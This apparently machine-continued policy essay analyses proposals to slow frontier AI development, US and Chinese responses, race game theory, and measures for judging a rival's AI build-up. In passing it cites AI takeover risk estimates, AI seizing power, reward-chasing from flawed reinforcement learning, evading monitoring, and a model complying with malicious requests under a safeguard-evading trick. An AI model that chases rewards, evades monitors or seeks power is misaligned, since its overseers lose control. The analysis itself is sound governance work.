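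Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's whole plan is too weak. He argues that companies could satisfy a law on risk reports without revealing much, and that Anthropic already writes one safety framework for a Californian law and another for its own use. The leading laboratories already test their models, so requiring tests changes little unless a bad result has consequences. He thinks even embedded evaluators have not received all the access the companies promised.

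His criticism is fair when a law requires only reports and tests. Amodei's proposal is stronger, because regulators could also block training and internal use, and companies could still be sued for carelessness. But without thresholds, an official who wanted to stop a powerful company would have to defend a contestable judgement about risk. The waiting period is easier to enforce because it applies even when a model looks safe.

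### Pacing within one country and between rivals

A week after the letter appeared, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four ways to act on it.

| Scheme | Limit on companies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute goes to running models for outside customers | Researchers could stockpile data and ideas for later |
| Compute shares | For example, at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | A customer could secretly produce training data for the company |
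| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps 9 months | Auditors must judge what counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | For example, less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month | Companies or officials could put pressure on the assessors |

Auditors often can't tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable. Compute shares get round this problem because the Project would make companies publish nearly everything they do with their safety compute. A company that used that compute to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try.

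A risk ceiling could be the best of these schemes if assessors were competent and independent, because it would reward safer methods as well as slower ones. But the risks in the Project's illustrative calculation are alarming. The Project supposes that racing at full speed brings a 75 percent chance of AI takeover, and that good regulation could cut this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. It says the lower figure would mean a risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies.

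At that rate the three companies would reach a combined 40 percent in about 17 months. If regulation lengthened the dangerous period to 30 months, each company would have to stay below about 0.6 percent a month. Probably no assessor could tell 0.6 percent from 1 percent. The Project has since become less keen on this approach, and Lifland now prefers limits on the compute that companies use for AI research, at least for now.

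Domestic pacing can last only as long as the American lead, which the Project put at four to eight months in August. It estimated that China would take longer, about a year, to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from distilling American models and using American algorithms. A year of slower progress might even preserve the lead if American companies spent it making their models harder to steal.

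An agreement with China could provide years, possibly decades, of extra time, but it would be harder to set up. The two governments would have to accept the same auditors and look for "dark compute", meaning chips outside the agreement. Auditors who work inside companies might be enough to catch a cheating firm, but a government can tamper with hardware and supply chains. The Project would therefore add devices such as taps on data centre networks and have both countries publish all their AI research. If the two countries signed without preparing, they might have to switch off most of their AI chips until inspectors were ready.

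During a long agreement, countries might go on accumulating chips that they could not use for AI research. If the agreement then collapsed, they could start using them all at once. The resulting jump in power could be larger than any that would have happened without the agreement, and each side would fear that the other might leave first. The Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to keep either side from racing ahead with its stockpile.

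Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time is needed. Amodei says the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rarely mentions international coordination. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume research and go as slowly as it could without losing.

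A pause would be a better signal than the sunk costs that Patell and Guest consider, because it would give up some of the lead that an aggressive government would need to dominate its rivals. The signal would be weaker if China thought the United States could resume and regain its lead within weeks.

### A halt before superintelligence

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, defend a stronger position in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They want governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere. Governments could then halt work towards superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely. Barnett and Scher prefer this to an American national project, light regulation or a standoff based on threats of sabotage.

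Scher, Barnett and colleagues followed this with a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times as much compute as the ban would allow. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. People could keep using existing models that were safe.

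Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would let authoritarian states get ahead and would delay great benefits. The worry about authoritarian states is a good reason not to stop alone, but a much weaker reason to reject a verified halt that includes China. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that bound everyone.

Delay could do harm even if everyone stops. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would lead to 6 million deaths that it could have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-year halt would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075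 percentage points. A 20-year halt would have to lower it by more than 1.5 points, or by more than 15 if superintelligence could have prevented every death.

This calculation leaves out future generations, whose inclusion would strengthen the case for delay, and suffering short of death, which would weaken it. The calculation suggests that the harm from waiting is a poor argument against a short halt if people use the time well. A halt lasting decades is much harder to justify unless the danger is large and the extra years keep reducing it.

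The AI Futures Project has also proposed a temporary halt by the United States and China, called AI 2040: Plan A. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* notes that current models could support years of growth even if frontier development stopped, but likens the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside self-interest. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), but an American law could not bind China.

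The draft treaty would let its members take protective action against countries that refused to join, up to sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. It therefore keeps part of MAIM, but states would know in advance how much computing was too much, and inspectors would provide evidence about members. The coalition would still have to rely on spies for evidence about countries outside the treaty, and a mistake about one of them could still start a war.

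Better algorithms would also weaken the limit on training. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after three years a legal training run could match one that had originally needed 27 times the compute. The draft treaty therefore bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would find this ban the hardest part to enforce, since a few researchers can develop an idea without a large data centre. The members could keep lowering the limit instead, but each reduction would forbid training that universities and ordinary companies had been free to do.

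## The case for staying ahead and refusing limits

A shared limit protects a country only if its rivals also keep to it. People who reject limits expect a less scrupulous country to overtake one that slows down in good faith. They also argue that a clear lead discourages rivals from challenging the leader, and that faster progress brings cures and cyber defences sooner.

### Washington's refusal

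Amodei published his call for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September 2026. The next day President Trump told reporters in Ireland that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He accepted that there could be guardrails, but said that "negative forces" were warning of things that wouldn't happen. On Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

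Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that Trump also argued that winning would help deal with the risks, and that AI would do "more good than bad, but by a lot". House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Later that month, after a summit with Xi Jinping that set up a channel for AI incidents, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put its lead at one to two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

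A lead that large would weaken the case against slowing down. If China did not slow down, the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait would use up about a third of a one-year lead, but all of a four-month lead, the low end of the AI Futures Project's estimate. Trump's refusal therefore makes more sense if he has overstated how far ahead America is.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, also objected, telling the companies to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission to slow down. He said they faced massive product liability if their models enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. He also suspected "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to win rules that would hold back newer competitors, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can usually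 bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones, but a warning can be correct even if the company giving it has a selfish reason to do so.

### A lead as protection

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028, up from "at least several months" when the paper came out.

Part of the case for staying ahead is that repressive governments might otherwise use powerful AI first. These governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and police everyone else, and AI could remove that constraint. Anthropic also expects that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. In April it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. If a Chinese company had built such a model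 first, the Chinese government could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure.

Anthropic also argues that a "neck-and-neck" race makes everyone less careful. A developer can spend three months on testing and still release first if it is a year ahead, but not if it is only a month ahead. Anthropic adds that Chinese companies currently take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In American government tests using a common trick for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

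These figures are a good reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but they don't show that a close race causes carelessness. An American lead would give Anthropic, OpenAI and Google time for safety work, but it wouldn't give any of them a reason to use it. Their closest competitors are one another, so much of the competitive pressure would remain.

Anthropic's paper argues that an overwhelming American advantage would help keep the peace, because it would be "a powerful deterrent to aggression" and would give Washington more leverage over Beijing. This is plausible once the advantage exists, since a weaker state has little to gain from challenging a much stronger one when both can see who would win. The danger comes before then, while the lead is growing. On Powell's account, a state attacks when it expects to be much weaker later, and Anthropic describes a lead that keeps growing and a window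 for locking it in. A Chinese leader who believed the paper would have a reason to act before 2028. China's nuclear weapons make open war an unlikely response, but sabotage or a blockade of Taiwan's chip exports would be less risky for Beijing.

Sarah Kreps argues in "Racing Toward Clarity", her chapter in Kreps and colleagues, that developing AGI faster could make strategic relations more stable. That could happen if governments feared imaginary breakthroughs more than real ones. But clarity could also lead to an attack. In the example based on Patell and Guest's argument, the rival held back while it was unsure that dominance was possible and attacked once it knew it was.

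Anthropic would build America's lead mainly by restricting China's access to chips. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study estimated that with tighter controls America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, further restrict chipmaking equipment and close a loophole that lets Chinese companies rent banned chips in foreign data centres. It also wants action against distillation, because copying models this way can shrink a lead built on chips. These measures would hurt Anthropic's competitors, so it isn't a neutral adviser, but the gap in chips is so large that its main point would probably hold even if the estimates were somewhat exaggerated.

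The best evidence that AI progress brings defences sooner comes from Firefox. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025, and almost 20 times as many as in an average month that year. A slower schedule would have delayed these fixes. But they also depended on restraint, because Anthropic gave defenders a head start by keeping the model from the general public, including people who would have used it to find and exploit the same bugs.

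### Staying ahead while slowing down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares the aim of staying ahead but not Trump's conclusion. His November essay proposing a speed limit also said that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In September, he had argued that coordinated pacing could provide the time without giving up America's lead. Chip controls would allow companies to slow down, and pacing would make them do so.

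This addresses the problem of American companies racing one another, which a lead over China does not solve. It also makes the plan depend on the controls working. If China kept closing the gap anyway, Amodei would have to choose between his two aims. According to The Indian Express, he has said that a slowdown must not let China overtake. In practice, China's progress would therefore limit how far an American programme could slow down.

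Amodei admits a related tension in his company's strategy. He hopes that responsible companies will lead others to adopt better practices, which works best when those companies are ahead, but he accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

### Beijing's reasons

Beijing also rejected a slowdown, though unlike Trump, its officials did not dismiss the danger. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that on 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. He called for open and inclusive development that benefits everyone. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* shows that the question he was answering mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American security, so Guo may have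 been objecting to that claim as much as to slowing down.

Guo gave fuller reasons a day later, in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He said that no country or company could solve the problem alone, and that global rules should rest on broad consensus, with the United Nations as the main channel. He also said that China gave equal weight to development and security. He pointed to the new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the authorities had released on Monday, and called for prompt safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control".

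The ministry also called AI's development a general trend that nobody can stop, according to РБК-Україна's *Китай слідом за Трампом не підтримує сповільнення розвитку ШІ*, a Ukrainian report that cites NBC News.

The harshest language came from Global Times, a state-backed newspaper. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that the newspaper, not the ministry, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". In a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Global Times accused him of trying to hold back China's AI with technological barriers, protect an American monopoly and "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

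Beijing's complaint about barriers has a clear basis in the export controls that Amodei wants to keep, but Beijing also has an interest in making it. A country that is behind benefits from open access to the leader's technology and would lose from a freeze that locked in the current ranking. Beijing was rejecting a different offer, so its statements reveal little about how it would respond to a limit that bound both countries equally and came with better access to chips.

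### The race as a two-player game

Like developers, two countries can end up racing even when both would prefer to go slower. The payoffs below are illustrative, and only their order and rough size matter. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In the second version, if either country races, the added risk of accidents lowers each country's payoff by 2.

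| A country's choice | No accident risk, rival holds back | No accident risk, rival races | Accident risk, rival holds back | Accident risk, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Race | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Without the accident risk, a country gets 1 more by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With the risk, a country does better to hold back if its rival does, because 3 is more than 2. It should still race if its rival races, because −1 is better than −2. It is therefore stable for both countries to hold back, and also for both to race. Game theorists call this coordination game a stag hunt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that two hunters would rather catch a stag together, but each prefers to go after a rabbit if the other won't help.

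Trust now matters, and a little algebra shows how much of it a country needs. Let *g* be what a country gains by racing, before counting accidents, and *c* the shared cost of accidents. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back always gives up *g*, but it avoids *c* only when the rival holds back too. It is therefore the better choice when

*p* > *g*/*c*.

In the table, *g* is 1 and *c*, the harm from accidents, is 2, so a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If *c* were 4, a one-in-four chance that the rival would hold back would be enough. If *c* were less than 1, the country should not hold back even if it were certain that its rival would.

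RAND published a more general version of this game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let *A* be the value of reaching AGI first and *B* the value of coming second. A careful country still has a chance *x* of beating a rival that races. The gain from racing is then

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*),

and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *g* exceeds *c* and a coordination game if it doesn't. Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one in four. The gain from racing is 2. If the loser could soon copy most of what the winner had, so that *B* rose to 8, the gain would fall to 0.5 and cooperation would need much less trust.

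The RAND model also allows for many rounds. AGI may arrive in any of them, and ordinary AI earns something in the meantime. Suppose *g* exceeds *c* by 1.8, which would rule out cooperation in a single round. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, two countries can still hold back if doing so earns each at least 0.2 more per round than racing alone would. At a 50 percent chance they would need an extra 1.8, so cooperation gets harder as AGI comes closer.

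In Root's model of mutual sabotage, the prospect of AGI-derived "wonder weapons" and the option of a pre-emptive strike both make the rivalry worse.

The game also shows where the opponents of limits differ from one another. Trump thinks *c* is small, so he would race whatever China did. Amodei thinks *c* is large but doubts that China would hold back without pressure and inspections. Evidence that AI is dangerous might change Trump's mind, while Amodei would need evidence that China would hold back.

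The liability that Sacks mentioned could act as a penalty for racing, and in this game any penalty above 1 would make holding back the best choice. American courts could impose such a penalty on American companies, but only after the damage was done and only up to what a company could pay, and they could do little about Chinese companies.

### The reply to the racers

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant most of what advocates of racing believe: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it alone would give a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gets it, and that others are racing or soon will be. They argue that racing would still be a mistake, even for a selfish country that expected to win.

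The winner of an AI race would still have to survive several dangers. An AI might seize power, its owners might misuse it, a frightened rival might start a preventive war, a series of disruptions might bring down social institutions, or competition might force people to hand over power gradually. Technical work on making AI follow its makers' intentions would remove only the first danger. Most of the others require treaties, laws and public debate, which better models can't speed up very much.

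Racing would also leave less time for technical safety work. If it doubled the speed of development, safety researchers would have half as long to study and use each generation of models before the next replaced it. Tests for dangerous abilities would also lose much of their value, because competition would keep developers from stopping when a test showed that a model was unsafe.

Racers reply that safety research needs powerful models to study. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying the available models to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well. This argument for pressing on was therefore stronger in 2023 than it is now.

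Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether leading the race would give a country a decisive advantage. That may require being many steps ahead, and rivals can prevent such a large lead by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. Recursive self-improvement might still produce one, but it would also make it more likely that no human controlled the resulting AI, in which case no country would have won.

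Their payoffs support a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. They start with the racers' version of the game, in which each country gets 2 if both race, and lower this to 1 because of the dangers. They then lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because the prize may be out of reach. A country now gets 3 against a restrained rival whether it races or not. Against a racing rival, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should still race.

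Two further arguments favour holding back. Cooperation has benefits of its own, such as joint safety research, and a country's choice affects what its rival does. The second argument can be enough by itself. In the game without accident risk, holding back is worth 3 times the chance that the rival then holds back, while racing is worth 1 plus 3 times the chance that the rival holds back anyway. Holding back is therefore better if it raises the rival's chance of restraint by more than about 33 percentage points, for example from 20 to 60 percent. It can have this effect only if the rival can see the choice and has time to respond.

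### The facts that would settle it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way yet. They pointed out that governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers moved freely between countries, and many of the best models were open-weight. This evidence is much weaker now, because Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories tend to keep their best models to themselves, and the American president talks openly of winning. But the warning that talk of a race can start one seems more plausible than it did. The American and Chinese governments have each told the other that they won't slow down, which in a coordination game gives both a good reason to race.

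Nobody knows whether China would hold back if the United States did, because neither government has tried it. If inspectors could verify it, a short pause by both countries in one kind of training would provide some evidence without setting either back much. It would not show what either country would do when more was at stake.

People also disagree about how much a lead is worth, and Anthropic's view is closer to its critics' than to Trump's. It warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage. If that is right, coming second for a year would be damaging but recoverable, and *g* would be smaller than "whoever wins AI, wins" implies. The case for racing is strongest if a short lead can become permanent, which would probably require AI research to speed up enormously while the leader stayed in control of it.

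Even if China were certain to race, racing might not be the best response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case. Racing is the best response in the RAND model, but Abraham and colleagues assume that one racer creates as much danger as two, and they acknowledge that dropping this assumption could change the result. Suppose instead that accidents lower each country's payoff by 2 if one races and by 4 if both do. A country whose rival is certain to race then gets −2 by holding back and −3 by racing.

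Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on where the danger comes from. American restraint would achieve little by itself if any careless developer a few months behind the frontier could cause a catastrophe. But if the most advanced models are the main danger, the leader creates most of it. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face in July was American, so as long as the United States stays ahead, it can probably reduce much of the immediate risk without waiting for China.

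## Which criteria can be applied to a frontier AI build-up

A government has to judge how dangerous a rival's AI project is before deciding whether to sabotage the project, reassure the rival, agree limits with the rival or try to outpace it. Older arms control tests relied on equipment that officials could count and on a known military purpose. Frontier AI has less equipment to count and seldom has only one purpose, but parts of the older tests still apply, and researchers have added new ones.

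### What could make a rival attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked when a state might go to war over AGI, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes four variables from a later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*:

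- the kind of shift in power that the state expects
- how well an attack or other preventive step would work
- what that step would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, including excessive demands the rival might make once it is stronger

Only the expected shift in power depends mainly on what the rival is building. Whether an attack would succeed and how much it would harm the attacker also depend on how well the rival protects its data centres and how it would retaliate. The expectation of conflict depends on how far the two states trust each other. Facts about a project can therefore be used to judge how strong a motive it creates for an attack, but not to predict whether one will happen.

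Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and judged that preventive war is unlikely, but they thought a state would be more likely to start one to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a state that already has AGI might have better means of attack, whereas a state that is behind would have to take on a stronger opponent. If they are right, a reviewer should consider the risk of attack on followers as well as leaders, because a country about to catch up could be in more danger than the leader was.

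These judgements come from reasoning about scenarios, since no state has yet fought over AGI, and they depend heavily on what leaders believe. According to the passage that Clark quotes, the danger is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think these will come quickly and last. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, thinks that beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress, and advises a leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will scale to superintelligence. People in Beijing might therefore see an American project as an expensive detour, even if people in Washington see it as a bid for dominance.

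### Eight questions about a build-up

The eight criteria below combine ideas from earlier work, but no government or researcher has proposed them as a set. They assume that an ability stays with whoever built it and that no one copies the model.

The first criterion is the size of the expected shift in power, which comes from Powell's work on preventive war. Warning time and reversibility come from Burdette and Demelash, who treat fast and lasting shifts as the most dangerous. Whether a build-up threatens a rival's deterrent is the criterion from Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues, and the question of offence or defence comes from Jervis. Vaynman and Volpe ask whether outsiders can tell military purposes from civilian ones, and Debs and Monteiro show why visibility matters. Hendrycks and Khoja, and later Amodei, singled out AI that builds its own successors.

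| Criterion | Question | Indicator | Who can observe it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | How much stronger would the builder become than its rivals? | Test scores of its best models, and how widely its armed forces and companies use them | The builder. Rivals can test only released models. | The best models may be secret, and high scores may add little military power. |
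| Warning time | Could a rival respond in time? | Months between model generations, compared with the months a rival needs to notice and react | The builder and embedded evaluators | Progress can speed up suddenly. |
| Threat to a rival's deterrent | Could the AI help to disable nuclear forces or block retaliation? | Work on tracking submarines, missile defence or entering command networks | Intelligence services, with difficulty | An imaginary ability can cause as much fear as a real one. |
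| Offensive or defensive effect | Does it help attackers more than defenders? | The share of discovered software flaws that somebody fixes | The builder and software makers | The balance can change as both sides invest. |
| Military or civilian purpose | Can outsiders tell which it is? | Separate hardware, networks or sites for military AI | Inspectors, and satellites for separate sites | A civilian system can change its use within hours. |
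| Visibility | Can rivals see enough to judge? | Power supply, chip purchases and evaluators' reports | Satellite analysts, chip suppliers and evaluators | Buildings are easy to see, but better algorithms are not. |
| Reversibility | Could the builder give up the ability, or could others catch up? | The time needed to restart after a shutdown, and the rival's lag | Inspectors for chips, hardly anyone for know-how | Researchers keep their knowledge when the chips go off. |
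| AI building its successors | How much research does AI do without human decisions? | The share of research that AI leads, and how much faster research has become | The builder and embedded evaluators | The builder chooses what counts as leading. |

Adding up the answers into a single score would be a mistake, because the meaning of some depends on others. For example, good visibility is reassuring if the expected shift in power is small, but if the shift is large, a rival can use it to see what to attack and when. A reviewer should therefore begin with the expected shift and the threat to the rival's deterrent. If both are clearly small, the other answers matter much less.

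The eight questions are most useful for deciding whether a build-up is destabilising. Whether a build-up is provocative depends on what the rival notices and believes, which may differ from the true answers. The answers can't show that a build-up is escalatory, because that depends on whether a confrontation is already under way.

### How the balance between attack and defence changes

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In these models, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker when both are spending little and the defender when both are spending a lot.

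A simplified example shows why this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 10 flaws, and that an attacker and a defender search equally hard, so each has the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender has missed. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))<sup>10</sup>.

If each side finds 2 percent of the flaws, the attacker has an 18 percent chance of getting in, and if each finds half, the chance rises to 94 percent. It falls to 9 percent if each finds 99 percent, because the defender has already fixed nearly all the flaws. Better AI could therefore make cyberspace much more dangerous before making it safer, so a reviewer would need to know which stage the two countries had reached.

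The example assumes that both sides have equally good tools. If the attacker found 90 percent of the flaws and the defender only 20 percent, the attacker would almost certainly get in. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, similarly thinks that a one-sided ability to find an adversary's weaknesses and disable its communications could greatly help conventional military operations, at least for a while. He expects AI to favour defence on land.

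Defenders also have to install the fixes, which can take years in power stations and weapons. A country with old equipment could remain vulnerable long after its AI had found every flaw.

### Telling military from civilian use

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have limited many weapons. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that dual use makes arms control difficult because of the access inspectors need. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors need more intrusive access to detect cheating. If the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, that access will reveal many unrelated secrets.

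A nuclear plant can serve civilian and military ends, but it belongs to a small, separate industry, so an inspector there learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. AI also has civilian and military uses, but it is not confined to a separate industry, so inspections could reveal more about a country's other military capabilities. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control.

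A builder's choices can sometimes make inspection easier. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos in remote areas, where they were more likely to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground and were designed to carry heavier loads. These choices made the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart, though nobody made them to help arms inspectors.

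In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe hope that leading states and companies will form an "AI cartel" that sets similar standards for military AI, such as technical watermarks. They expect companies to join if it wins them government contracts or protects their access to rich markets. Watermarks would help a rival recognise declared military systems, but they would do much less to show that an unmarked system was harmless, since a government hiding a weapon would leave the watermark off.

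AI could also make other weapons harder to recognise. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so it might look like a civilian cargo ship. During the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh, fighters quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. Vaynman and Volpe think AI could shorten such conversions from months to hours.

### Why training compute is not enough

Training compute is an attractive measure because chips and electricity leave traces that outsiders can count. In late 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended it as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine, since the best language models had consistently been trained with the most compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used compute this way, asking developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

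That threshold would now miss some of the most capable models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the progress of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, many of them far less. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that some of them had advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that people often overestimate how much compute the company's models need.

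A lower threshold would catch more of these models, but it would also catch more ordinary ones, and better algorithms would keep making it out of date. Training compute also doesn't measure how many copies of a model its owner can run. A state could double the number of AI systems it has working as researchers or hackers by doubling its chips, without training a new model. For that kind of build-up, the total number of chips is a better measure than the size of any training run.

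OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure on 22 November 2026. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. They can then measure its loss on text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct tokens probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, the loss is

−(log *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + log *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*.

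A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's test data, and a later model that began solving open mathematics problems had a loss of about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 40 to 47 percent. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7.

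Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measures and not to cross them until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal did not specify the milestone or who would verify it.

Kaplan welcomed the data but thought loss alone would make a poor limit, because it leaves out the second stage of training. In that stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, such as working code. IT之家 gives his comparison of four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

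| Model | Loss after the first stage | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same problem, with almost identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

A limit could also lead companies to make the loss look better or worse without changing what a model can do. They might also rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in harmful ways if the training tasks have flaws. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies divide text into tokens differently and use different data, which makes their losses hard to compare, but he still considers the measure highly useful. A sharp fall in one company's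 loss, measured the same way each time, would be good evidence that it is developing a stronger model.

Kaplan suggests scoring models once all their training is complete, testing whether they can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research and admitting outside evaluators. He also favours a waiting period similar to Amodei's. Most of these measures would require access that companies have so far given to few outsiders, so they would suit a regulator better than a foreign intelligence service.

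### What capability tests add and miss

Capability tests more directly measure what a rival fears. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes threat simulations, in which novices might try to carry out the main steps of a simulated biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success shows how much the model would help a real attacker, which neither compute nor loss could show.

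For general ability, researchers can combine many tests. hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that the index places models and tests on one scale, so that a model doesn't have to take every test. In the usual form of this method, the expected score of a model with ability *C* on a test of difficulty *D* is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>),

where *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before. A rival that had planned its response on the earlier trend would have had much less time than it expected.

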